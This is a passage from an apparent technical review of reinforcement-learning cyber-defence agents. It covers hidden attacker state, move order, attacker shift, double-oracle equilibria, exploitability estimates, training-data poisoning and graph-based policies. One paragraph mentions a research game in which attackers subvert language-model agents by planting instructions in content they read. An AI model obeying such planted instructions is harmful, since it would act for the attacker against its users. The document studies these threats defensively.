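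$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

A recently scanned host and one the attacker has never scanned can both show no current activity, but the probability of a hidden attacker is 0.31 on the first and zero on the second. If the defender eventually loses 10 points to a hidden attacker and 1 point for a restore, it should restore the recently scanned host, where waiting has an expected loss of 3.1 points, and leave the other alone. A policy that receives only current activity gets the same input for both hosts, so it cannot distinguish them however long it trains. Break-ins that start and end within one step cause the same problem.

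The observations here violate the Markov property, because what happens next depends on an earlier scan that the current observation does not include. McFadden and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which the task has no real sequence. A malware detector may judge a series of unrelated files, and its verdict on one file does not affect which file comes next. With a discount factor of 0.99, training still credits each verdict with the rewards from later files, so the policy may learn connections that do not exist. For such tasks, the researchers recommend contextual bandits, a simpler method that learns only from the immediate reward.

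McFadden and colleagues retrained Link, the web-testing program, to see how much it matters when different inputs look the same to the policy. Link's original observation could cause this because it used a single feature for several types of HTML tag. Giving each type its own value increased the observation from 47 numbers to 53. Over 20 runs, the share of vulnerabilities found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, or about three more of the benchmark's 32.

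McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the 95% confidence intervals (59.4% to 90.9% and 76.7% to 94.0%) overlap widely. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the change had no effect. The result is suggestive at best, although the fix takes so little effort that it is worth making anyway. Link's designers could easily restore the missing information because they had it and discarded it, whereas a network defender often never had it.

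### Giving the policy a memory

Past observations can sometimes supply information missing from the current one. The simplest method is to stack the last few observations into one input. Stacking four of CAGE 2's 52-bit observations produces an input of 208 bits, which is still small but excludes a scan from five steps ago.

A recurrent policy instead keeps a running summary of the past, as CyberWorld's model does, and uses it to choose each action. The most common type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, can process a stored series of observations directly. Both networks have to learn which past information is useful, using the same delayed rewards that make the rest of the task slow to learn.

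The third remedy is to keep updating the defender's belief, its probability for each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts the network's new state, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that would explain the new observation. The 31% above comes from one such update for one host. Tracking a whole network is much harder because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of hosts. The formal model of CAGE 2 by Hammar and colleagues has five possible conditions for each of 13 hosts, so there are up to $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion, states. The result also depends heavily on the assumed attacker. If the attacker followed only half of its scans with an exploit, the probability of a hidden break-in would fall from 31% to about 5%, and restoring the host would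 no longer be worthwhile.

Designers can also add memory by hand. MiniCAGE's 78-number observation includes a value for each host that is 2 during a scan, 1 if the attacker scanned the host earlier, and 0 otherwise. This value separates the two quiet hosts in the example. But it does not record when the scan happened, so once the attacker has scanned the whole network, every host shows at least 1 for the rest of the episode.

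Adding historical information to an agent's observations can work better than a learned memory. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, compared several versions of PPO on simulated networks of five to eight hosts that changed with every episode. They tuned each version separately, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The added history beat both the LSTM and the transformer, and the fastest policies learned up to four times faster than the others.

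This is less certain to hold for network defence. In the simulator that Simon and colleagues used, a host's operating system and services stay fixed during an episode, so anything the tester discovers remains true. A defender's notes go out of date as the attacker moves. A learned memory might be better at identifying which notes are still accurate, but no kind of memory can recover an event that left no trace in any observation.

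### Who moves first

Hicks and colleagues advise against turn-based simulators unless the problem has a natural order, because real attackers do not wait for defenders to act. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) still trains its defenders in turn-based CAGE 2 games, where each side acts once per step.

McFadden and colleagues tested how much the order of moves matters in MiniCAGE. They trained defenders with the attacker moving first, the defender moving first, or a random order, then tested them under all three. The table shows average returns, where zero is a perfect score.

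| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Policies trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when the attacker went first, while those trained to move second lost only about a third more when they moved first.

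McFadden and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry, but the simulator's rules suggest a reason. Suppose the latest observation shows an exploit on a server. A defender that moves first can choose Remove, which carries no penalty and removes the attacker before it gains root access. If the attacker moves first, it gains root access before Remove takes effect, so Remove fails. A policy that learned to rely on Remove will then always act one step too late, and it has had little practice with servers where the attacker has root access.

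A policy trained to move second cannot rely on Remove in this way. It has to learn to use Restore, which works even against root access, or to place decoys before an attack arrives. Both still work when the policy moves first, though some of its restores are then unnecessary, which would fit the small drop from −15.8 to −21.0. Counting how often each policy used Remove and Restore would test this explanation, but McFadden and colleagues report only the scores.

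Moving first also helps the defender in Yawning Titan. Bates and colleagues calculated that, when decoys are available, it lowers the best possible result from 0.9 compromised nodes to zero.

Policies trained with the attacker always first scored −18.3 when tested on random orders, better than the −24.6 scored by policies trained on random orders, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. One possible reason is that a random order adds another hidden variable, so the same action in what looks like the same situation can succeed on one step and fail on the next. Bates and colleagues recommend random ordering for evaluation, which still makes sense, but on this evidence, which comes from a single simulator, the harder fixed order is better for training.

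Even the default order in which the attacker and defender act is uncertain. In their main text, McFadden and colleagues say the defender originally acts first in MiniCAGE, but their appendix puts the attacker first. Bates and colleagues call attacker-first standard in CAGE 2. Anyone who reuses a published policy would need to know which order was used in training.

Some newer simulators give actions a duration instead. In NetForge, an exploit that starts at step 0 and takes five steps fails if the defender isolates the host at step 2, because isolation takes only one step. This is closer to how a real response works, but the defender still wins every tie, so the order of actions is still partly arbitrary. Hicks and colleagues also mention R3ACE, a simulator that runs in continuous time, but so far its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

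Simulators also compress the timescale of an attack. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders gain access months or years before they act. If a step takes 30 seconds, a 100-step episode lasts 50 minutes, so training on such episodes never includes an attacker who waits a day. Longer episodes alone would not help much, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty loses half its weight in about 35 minutes and has practically none if it is a month away. Hicks and colleagues suggest considering formulations without a fixed end for such problems.

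### Tests that are too easy

A simulator can also leave out whatever makes the real task difficult. McFadden and colleagues measured this with SQIRL, a program that tests websites for SQL injection. This flaw lets an attacker's input alter a database query. Many real websites sanitise input, or clean it before it reaches the database. The researchers trained one group of agents on flaws with and without sanitising, and another on the same flaws without any sanitising, with 20 runs in each group.

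| Training | Easy flaws found (no sanitising) | Hard flaws found (behind sanitising) |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 88.5% | 41.1% |
| Easy flaws only | 88.7% | 29.8% |

If tested only on easy flaws, the two groups would have looked equally good, and both would have looked more than twice as good as they are against a common protection. Training on hard cases helped, but even the better group missed well over half of those cases.

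The confidence intervals for the hard flaws, 33.9% to 48.4% and 22.9% to 36.8%, overlap slightly, but by the same rough calculation as for Link, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This makes it stronger evidence than the Link result. However, the benchmark has only ten test cases, and the intervals reflect variation between training runs, not how the result might change with other websites.

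The difficulty of a simulated network-defence task depends largely on the attacker. One of NetForge's scripted attackers attempts exploits without first scanning for services. The simulator requires a scan before an exploit can succeed, so this attacker never breaks into a host, even if the defender does nothing.

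## When the attacker changes

A policy trained against NetForge's harmless attacker would have no practice with break-ins when a competent attacker arrived. The effects of milder changes are harder to judge. A new attacker changes the transition function $P$, and the drop in performance depends on the size of that change and how long the damage lasts.

### How much a small change can cost

For a fixed policy, let $P(s' \mid s)$ and $P'(s' \mid s)$ be the probabilities of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in training and in use. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the distance between $P(\cdot \mid s)$ and $P'(\cdot \mid s)$ is at most $d$ for every state $s$. For example, if an attacker departs from its training behaviour with probability 0.01 on each step, this bound holds with $d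 = 0.01$.

Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the policy's expected returns from $s$ under $P$ and $P'$. Every reward lies between 0 and $R$ and depends only on the state and action, so the current step contributes the same amount to both returns. The difference comes from what follows:

$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - P'(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - V'(s')\big].$$

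In the first sum, a probability of at most $d$ moves from better states to worse ones, and no two states differ in value by more than $R/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of differences like the one on the left, so it cannot exceed $\Delta$, the largest such difference in any state. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma d R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma d R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

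With $\gamma = 0.99$, $d = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing when an attacker behaves differently one time in a hundred.

The bound is loose by only a factor of about two. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a clean host earns the defender 1 point per step, and the training attacker never breaks in, so the return is 100. A new attacker breaks in with probability 0.01 per step, after which the defender can never recover the host and it earns nothing. The return falls to $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 50.3$. A more careful derivation shows that this loss of 49.7 is the largest that such a change can cause.

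Actual losses can be much smaller because defenders can usually repair damage. If a policy recovers from any setback within ten steps, two states differ in value by at most $10R$ instead of $100R$, and the same derivation limits the loss to 9.9. Losses can also be smaller if the new attacker behaves differently only in places it seldom reaches. For example, a change of tactics inside the operational subnet hardly matters if the defender stops most intruders at the user machines.

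Once $d$ exceeds about 0.0101, the formula no longer rules out losing the entire return, so researchers have to measure the effect of larger changes.

### Training on one attacker and meeting another

In MiniCAGE, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against B-line (the direct attacker), Meander (the thorough one) or a mixture of the two, then tested every defender against each attacker and against the mixture. The table shows the defenders' average returns.

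| Attacker in training | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on both attackers reduces this kind of damage, and a defender trained on both does beat each specialist against the attacker missing from that specialist's training. But its average score over both attackers is −60.2, barely better than the −61.4 from B-line training, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Mixed training mainly redistributed the losses, since the defender scored about 21 points worse against B-line and about 25 points better against Meander.

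Some of these losses may come from poor learning. The Meander-trained defender scored −61.0 against Meander, while the single PPO policies in the CAGE 2 competition lost only about 23 or 24 points against it over 100 steps. The scores may not be strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that training on Meander was far from finished. Longer training might therefore make the mixed defender look better.

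The best choice of defender depends on how often each attacker turns up. If a share $m$ of attacks come from Meander, the expected losses are

- $19.0 + 85.1m$ after training on B-line,
- $40.2 + 39.0m$ after training on both,
- $79.0 - 18.0m$ after training on Meander.

B-line training is best while $m$ is below 46%, mixed training between 46% and 68%, and Meander training above that.

### Random variation, drift and adaptation

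If both attackers arrive at random and $m$ stays constant, the problem is stationary. The attacker's type is another hidden part of the state, and some policy has the lowest expected loss. Training on the same mixture of attackers is the right approach, and a policy with memory can learn to recognise the type from the first few moves.

Tactics can also drift. Suppose Meander's share of attacks rises from 20% to 60% over a year. The expected loss of the B-line-trained defender grows from 36 to 70 points, although the defender hasn't changed and each attack looks familiar. The mixed defender, which was the worse choice at the start of the year, would lose 64 points. The owner has to notice the change in the mix and retrain or replace the policy.

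An adaptive attacker chooses $m$ after studying the defender. Against the B-line-trained defender it always plays Meander, so the loss is 104.1 rather than the average of 61.4. Retraining the defender does not solve this problem, because the attacker can then adapt to the new policy.

McFadden and colleagues found that 23 of the 66 studies they reviewed did not address any of the changes of this sort inherent in their task, and another 13 addressed only some. The most common failure was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, never change their behaviour.

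### Self-play

One response is to train the attacker as well. In self-play, both sides learn at the same time, each against the other's latest policy. This produces attacks that nobody scripted, but the two sides can end up cycling through the same policies. The MiniCAGE scores contain such a cycle. Meander does the most damage to a defender trained on B-line, so the defender retrains on Meander. B-line then does more damage than Meander (79.0 against 61.0), so the defender goes back to training on B-line.

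In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) used self-play to train defenders in an extended version of Yawning Titan. The ransomware attacker's goal is to control at least 80% of the network, and the advanced persistent threat (APT) attacker's goal is to obtain the data on one valuable node. Alerts detect 60% of the attacker's activity, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Two defenders each trained against a different one of these attackers. A third faced one of the two at random in each game, and a fourth did the same using a hierarchical policy that switches between two specialists.

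On 50-node networks, the defenders trained on both attackers did best on average, but they still lost most games. The highest win rates were 31% against ransomware and 4.6% against the APT. The hierarchical defender had the best average over both attackers, at 17.6%.

The defender's mean reward of 383 makes it look better than its win rate does, because a win is worth 5,000 points. Wins contributed about 880 points per game on average, so the defender's actions must have lost it nearly 500. The interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of games, was −370. Galinkin and colleagues say multi-type training produces a robust defender, which is hard to reconcile with these win rates. They blame the imperfect alerts in part. Short training is another possible cause. The defender that met attackers at random played only 3,500 training games, while Bates and colleagues trained each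 MiniCAGE policy on 25,000 simulated attacks.

### Double oracle, step by step

The double oracle algorithm avoids going in circles by keeping old policies. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. A strategy here may be mixed, meaning that a player draws one of several policies at random before each episode. Each side starts with a small pool of policies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

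1. **Restricted equilibrium.** Solve the game in which both sides may use only the policies in their pools.
2. **Best responses.** For each side, find the best possible policy against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, including policies outside the pool.
3. **Expansion.** Add any policy that improves on the equilibrium to its side's pool, and repeat. If neither side can improve, stop.

The MiniCAGE scores can serve as a small payoff matrix. Suppose the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss, and the only candidates are the two attackers and three defenders in the cross-test. The attacker pool and the defender pool each start with the B-line entry.

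| Round | Defender's strategy | Attacker's strategy | Expected loss | Best available improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-line-trained | B-line | 19.0 | Attacker adds Meander, gaining 85.1 |
| 2 | B-line-trained | Meander | 104.1 | Defender adds Meander-trained, saving 43.1 |
| 3 | 17% B-line-trained, 83% Meander-trained | 42% B-line, 58% Meander | 68.5 | Defender adds the policy trained on both, saving 5.6 |
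| 4 | 32% trained on both, 68% Meander-trained | 32% B-line, 68% Meander | 66.7 | None |

In round 3, a defender that draws the B-line-trained policy with probability $p$ loses $79.0 - 60.0p$ against B-line and $61.0 + 43.1p$ against Meander. These losses are equal at $p \approx 0.17$, where the attacker gains nothing by favouring either type. The same reasoning gives the final mixture, which no longer uses the B-line-trained policy.

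The last column shows the exploitability of each pair of strategies, which is the most either side could gain by switching. Exploitability falls from 85.1 to zero, although the defender's expected loss rises from 19.0 to 66.7. The 19.0 in round 1 was the loss against an attacker that had not yet adapted.

Equilibrium play protects the defender against an attacker who knows its strategy. Against such an attacker, the mixed-trained policy alone loses 79.2, and the final mixture reduces that to 66.7. But if B-line and Meander arrive equally often, the mixed-trained policy loses only about 60, which is more than 6 points per episode better than the mixture. The protection also depends on secrecy, because an attacker who could identify the policy drawn from the mixture in time to choose the more damaging attack would raise the loss back to about 79.

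### What learning cannot guarantee

Real problems have too many policies to list, so reinforcement learning has to supply the best responses. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) used this approach to decide which security alerts to investigate. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applied it to defenders that keep changing a system's configuration, and noted that double oracle is certain to converge if both sides have finitely many policies. That guarantee also requires exact best responses, which PPO and DQN do not provide.

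With learned responses, the algorithm stops when training fails to find an improvement, even if one exists. In the MiniCAGE example, failing to find the mixed-trained defender in round 3 would worsen the result by less than two points. Failing to find Meander in round 1 would be far worse, because weak training of the attacker makes the defender look safer than it is. The algorithm would stop and report a loss of 19.0 and an exploitability of zero, although the defender would still lose 104.1 to Meander.

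Training strong attackers is also expensive. If each policy needs 2.5 million steps, ten rounds with one new policy per side need 50 million.

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, analyse one source of error. Their method, MetaDOAR, saves time by considering only a few devices at each step. If leaving out the other devices costs at most $\Delta_{\max}$ in expected return at any one decision, the resulting policy falls short of the best response by at most

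$$\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

or 100 times $\Delta_{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The result is then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. But the proof assumes that the program knows the true value of every action, and it ignores errors in learning. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for the policies that training actually produces.

### CyGym and larger networks

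MetaDOAR builds on a simulator that *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) introduced for games between an attacker and a defender. The defender earns points for work its machines complete and loses points for compromised machines. The game is therefore general-sum, meaning one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The solver looks for better responses instead of best ones. It searches for good actions one device at a time and then combines them. *CyGym* acknowledges that this method can miss attacks that pay off only when they hit two devices together.

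The test case imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The table shows the attacker's average payoffs. The preset defence scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30 days.

| Attacker | Equilibrium defence | Random defence | No defence | Preset defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
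| Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| Does nothing | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |

The equilibrium attacker does better than the two simple attackers against the equilibrium defence, as expected, but it earns less than a random attacker against the preset defence. This is consistent with the theory, because an equilibrium strategy only has to be a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. A defender trained against the equilibrium attacker therefore may not have faced the attacker that is most dangerous to some other defence.

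The differences are also smaller than they appear from the payoffs. An attacker that does nothing still earns 971, because 40% of the machines start out compromised. The equilibrium attacker earns slightly more against the equilibrium defence than against none, probably because that defence also protects the defender's work rather than only minimising the attacker's payoff. The reported standard deviation of the 1,328 is only 0.001, even though machines join and leave the simulator at random, so the test runs probably did not cover much of that randomness.

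CyGym can also give the attacker a zero-day, an exploit unknown to the defender. The defender knows only how likely each possible exploit is, and learns which one the attacker holds when the attacker uses it. An equilibrium attacker with one zero-day received a payoff of 954 against no defence, 780 against the preset defence and 612 against the equilibrium defence. The defender's payoff was −1,500 with the preset defence and −32 with the equilibrium defence. This is evidence that planning for an unknown exploit can help, but the defender knew the distribution from which the exploit was drawn, and a real zero-day may lie outside anything the designer listed.

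The equilibrium also depends on the reward. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of completed work or the penalty for defensive actions, the defender scanned less. In extreme cases it stopped defending entirely, much like the defender in the earlier example that abandons a host once the penalty for restoring it is too high.

MetaDOAR extends the approach to networks of 10,000 devices, where it considers four devices at each step with the published settings. Its average payoff per device was the highest of the seven methods at every network size tested. It was 0.140 at 1,000 devices and 0.010 at 10,000, compared with 0.070 and 0.006 for the original CyGym solver.

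These results rest on two training runs per method, and the payoffs are weak evidence of robustness. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, but its measure appears to average the attacker's and defender's payoffs, which would always give zero in such a game. Even the defender's payoff alone would be ambiguous, because a defender also scores well against a weak opponent. To show that a policy holds up against an attacker who adapts, researchers need to measure its exploitability.

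### Measuring exploitability

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, do report exploitability. For a defender's mixture $p$ and an attacker's mixture $q$, with payoff matrices $D$ and $A$, they define it as

$$\varepsilon(p,q) = \max\Big\{\max_i (Dq)_i - p^{\top}Dq,\;\; \max_j (Ap)_j - q^{\top}Ap\Big\}.$$

The first part of exploitability is how much the defender could gain by switching to its best single policy, and the second is how much the attacker could gain by doing the same. If payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, an exploitability of 0.05 means neither side could gain more than 5% of that range.

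The paper aims to fill in the matrices with fewer simulated episodes. With 14 policies on each side there are 196 pairs, so measuring them all at four episodes per pair takes 784 episodes. The new method simulates only some pairs and predicts the others with a model trained on earlier measurements. It prioritises simulating pairs that occur often in the current equilibrium and for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

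Errors in the estimated payoffs can matter a lot. If every estimated payoff is within $\tau$ of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated game has a true exploitability of at most $2\tau$. The widest confidence interval in the MiniCAGE cross-test extends about 18 points either side of the estimate. Even if every true score is that close to its estimate, the bound for the worked example is about 36 points, which is more than half of the example's equilibrium loss.

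Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which weights each error by how often the opponent plays the policy involved. If each side's equilibrium uses only two of 21 policies, measuring 80 of the 441 pairs is enough to keep errors in the other predictions from affecting the result. If each side uses 12, the number rises to 360, so prediction saves few measurements.

The first tests of the method used artificial games whose true payoffs could be calculated. The table shows exploitability after 12 rounds, averaged over 16 runs. In the game with informative descriptions, the model receives features that help it predict each policy's payoffs. In Colonel Blotto, players divide soldiers among several battlefields.

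| Method | Episodes | Informative descriptions | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Search for low-regret pairs | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of pairs | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Measure every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The gains over the other methods that don't measure every pair are large and statistically significant. Measuring every pair was still clearly better in Colonel Blotto, where equilibria use many policies, but the difference in the other game could be due to chance.

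The researchers also tested the new method on CyGym and on a game they created, in which an attacker subverts language-model agents by planting instructions in content they read. In both, the method reached the lowest exploitability with the fewest simulations. But the tests used fixed pools of policies, six per side in CyGym and seven in the other game, and measured exploitability only within those pools. A defender with low measured exploitability can still be seriously vulnerable to an attacker outside the pool, as it would be if training failed to find Meander. The experiments support the claim that the method saves simulations, but do not show that the resulting defenders would withstand a newly trained attacker.

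### Attacks on the training process

An attacker may also interfere with the defender's learning, which researchers call poisoning. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) studied defenders learning to protect a critical server on an emulated network of 100 nodes. They found that an attacker who could falsify some of the training readings could cause the defender to learn worse decisions, even without access to the defender's model or a view of the whole network.

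One countermeasure tries to identify and reverse the false readings before the defender learns from them. In tests, it reduced the harm and had little effect on training when there was no attack. It searches for corrections that make the currently preferred action look better, so it may be less dependable early in training, when that preference is still poor.

When attackers change tactics, the usual remedy is to retrain the policy on recent incidents, but an intruder may have poisoned the training data by tampering with the incident records. Retraining less often gives the intruder fewer opportunities to influence the policy, but leaves the old policy in place for longer as tactics change.

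## When the network changes

Even if attackers never change their tactics, a policy can stop working well when someone adds a laptop to the network or changes the machines' addresses. Whether it keeps working depends largely on how its designer represented the network in its input.

### One slot per host

A typical CAGE 2 policy is a neural network with one input for each of the 52 observed bits and one output for each of the 145 actions. Adding a fourteenth host would increase these to 56 inputs and 156 outputs. The existing policy could not process the longer observation or choose any of the eleven new actions, so someone would have to enlarge the neural network and train it again.

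Designers can leave spare slots for hosts that join the network later. In CAGE 4, each subnet has 16 slots for hosts, and the simulator treats actions on empty slots as invalid (Dudman and Bull, 2025, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*). A spare slot lets the policy run when a host joins, but if the slot was empty throughout training, the policy has not learned how to defend a host there.

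Slots also cause problems when the number of hosts stays the same. Suppose a workstation connects to a file server, which connects to a database. The policy receives three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each of which is 1 if the host in that slot has an alert and 0 otherwise. During training, the workstation is in slot 1, the file server in slot 2 and the database in slot 3. The policy learns to score restoring the hosts in these slots as $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_3$ respectively. The first score is negative because alerts on the workstation are usually false. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and the policy takes the action with the highest score.

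Now the owner reassigns the addresses, which puts the database in slot 1, the workstation in slot 2 and the file server in slot 3.

| Alert on | Input before | Action before | Input after | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | (1, 0, 0) | Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | Restores the workstation |
| File server | (0, 1, 0) | Restores the file server | (0, 0, 1) | Restores the file server |
| Database | (0, 0, 1) | Restores the database | (1, 0, 0) | Nothing |

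The machines, their connections and the attacker are unchanged, but the policy now restores the workstation after false alarms and does not respond to break-ins on the database.

A defender with an accurate inventory could avoid this by mapping every machine back to its old slot. This is easy, but it does not help with additional hosts. An attacker or penetration tester cannot do it, because they discover the network during the attack.

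### A test of address reassignment

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests how attacking agents cope with new network addresses. In its simulator, NetSecGame, the attacker starts on a client machine and has 100 steps to find a server that holds certain data, break into it and send the data to a machine on the internet. The network has two subnets of five hosts. The learning agents trained on five versions of this network that differed only in their addresses, and every agent was tested on a sixth.

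| Agent | Wins on the new addresses | Training episodes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 6% | None | None |
| DQN, two versions | 2% and 3% | 5,000 | Hand-designed features |
| DDQN with a text encoder | 0% | Not given | A list of every possible action |
| Reptile | 3% | 100,000 | Practice on the new network |
| MAML | 40% | 100,000 | 150 practice episodes on the new network |
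| Language model with smaller trained models | 52% | Trained on logged games | A large model at every step |
| Concept-based learner | 66% | 331,000 | Hand-written translation rules |
| Language model alone | 95% | None | A large model at every step |

DDQN is a variant of DQN that overestimates the value of actions less. The DDQN version of the agent converted a text description of the network, including its addresses, into a list of numbers. When the researchers encoded the same situations under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters, so a new range gave the agent unfamiliar inputs. This would explain a fall from 100% on the training addresses to zero on the new ones. But the paper also reports a zero win rate on a training network, and if that figure is right, the agent had no successful policy to transfer.

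The DQN result is also hard to interpret. The two versions of DQN won 25% and 35% of games when trained and tested on a single network, but only 2% or 3% when trained on five address ranges and tested on a sixth. Their inputs contained no addresses, only features such as the number of services on a host, so memorised addresses cannot be the direct cause of the drop. Training on several address ranges in turn may have made learning harder, or the order in which the simulator lists actions may have affected the results.

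The concept-based learner replaces each address with a description, such as a controlled host with a certain port open. If several hosts fit the description, it usually picks one at random. Its 66% win rate is the best among the agents that learned by trial and error in the simulator. The summary table gives it an average return of 62, almost the same as the language model's 64, but the 62 must be on a different scale, because under the simulator's own rewards, winning two-thirds of games in about 50 steps each and losing the rest would give a return near zero.

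MAML, described below, could keep training on the new network before its test. This training lasted 150 episodes, or up to 15,000 steps, and a real intruder could hardly practice that many attacks unnoticed.

The language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, won 250 of 263 games with no training on the task. It reads addresses as text and can infer what each machine does from the current description. It lost twelve of the other thirteen games because it reached the limit on invalid actions. This approach runs a large model at every step, and Ondřej and colleagues rate the computation required as high but did not measure it.

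The study used only one new address range, so it cannot show how much results vary between reassignments. It also did not test a graph-based agent, the design that deals with relabelling most directly.

### Scoring each host on a graph

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a defender of this kind and trained it with PPO. It chooses an action in four steps:

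1. **Build a graph.** Each host becomes a node with a list of features, such as its operating system and whether it appears compromised. Edges show which machines can communicate. In CAGE 2, files, open ports and subnets are nodes too.
2. **Pass messages.** Each node combines its own features with those of its neighbours, and a small neural-network layer transforms the result. After two rounds, a node has information from up to two links away.
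3. **Share the weights.** Every node uses the same layer, so a larger network needs no new weights.
4. **Score each host.** A second shared network gives each host one score per action. The policy turns the scores for all hosts into probabilities and chooses one action on one host.

One round of message passing can be written as

$$H = \sigma(\hat{A} X W),$$

where each row of $X$ holds one host's features, $\hat{A}$ records the connections and how much weight each neighbour gets, $W$ holds the shared weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Relabelling the hosts reorders the rows of $X$, which is the same as multiplying by a permutation matrix $P$. It also reorders the rows and columns of $\hat{A}$, which becomes $P\hat{A}P^{\top}$. The output is then

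$$\sigma(P\hat{A}P^{\top}\,P X W) = \sigma(P\hat{A} X W) = P\,\sigma(\hat{A} X W) = PH,$$

because $P^{\top}P$ relabels the hosts and then undoes it. Each host keeps its old output and takes it to its new position. More rounds and the shared scoring step preserve this property.

In the three-host example, a rule of this type could score the restore of host $i$ as

$$s_i = 2a_i + 2v_i + \tfrac{1}{2}n_i - 3,$$

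where $a_i$ is 1 if the host has an alert, $v_i$ is 1 if it is a server, and $n_i$ is the number of its neighbours with alerts. Doing nothing scores 0. After an alert on the database, the scores are 1 for the database, −0.5 for the file server and −3 for the workstation, so the policy restores the database in whichever slot it appears. After an alert on the workstation alone, every restore has a negative score and the policy does nothing. A fourth host would get its score from the same formula.

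Entity-based policies achieve something similar without a graph. They treat the network as a list of hosts and other objects, and a transformer compares every item with every other. Symes Thompson and colleagues found that such a policy beat a conventional one on unseen Yawning Titan networks, according to Ondřej and colleagues' review of earlier work.

### What relabelling does not cover

The proof applies only when the same network is given new labels. It does not guarantee a good defence of a network with different connections, and a missing or outdated edge can still lead the policy to choose a poor action.

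The policy always gives the same score to two hosts with identical features and surroundings. If only one of them stores payroll data, the policy cannot favour it unless a feature records the difference. King and colleagues therefore added a flag that marks the factory's server in CAGE 2 as critical. Someone has to set such flags correctly for each new network.

With two rounds of messages, an attack three links away from a host also can't affect that host's score. King and colleagues addressed this in a second version, which combines information from all hosts into a summary of the network and gives it to each host. They compute the summary as an average or a maximum of the hosts' values. They advise against using a sum because, in a much larger network, the total can be unlike those in training.

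### Results for the graph-based defender

In Yawning Titan, the researchers trained each policy for 5 million steps on one random network and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a host. The fixed-order version also passes messages on the graph, but then joins the results into one list with a slot for each host.

| Defender | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 40 nodes |
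|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, ordinary observations | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph, fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph, local information | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph, with a network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

King and colleagues suggest that larger networks gave the policies more varied experience and so produced more general behaviour. This doesn't explain why the version with a summary did worse on 20 nodes than on 10. Each policy trained on a single random network, so some of the differences may be due to the particular network used.

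The CAGE 2 results show more clearly how generality reduces performance. The table sums the average returns from six tests, one for each combination of two attackers and three episode lengths.

| Defender | Original network | Every host reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | −54.6 | Not reported |
| Graph, fixed order | −57.3 | −1,950.7 |
| Graph, local information | −62.1 | Changed by less than 2% |
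| Graph, with a network summary | −60.1 | Changed by less than 2% |

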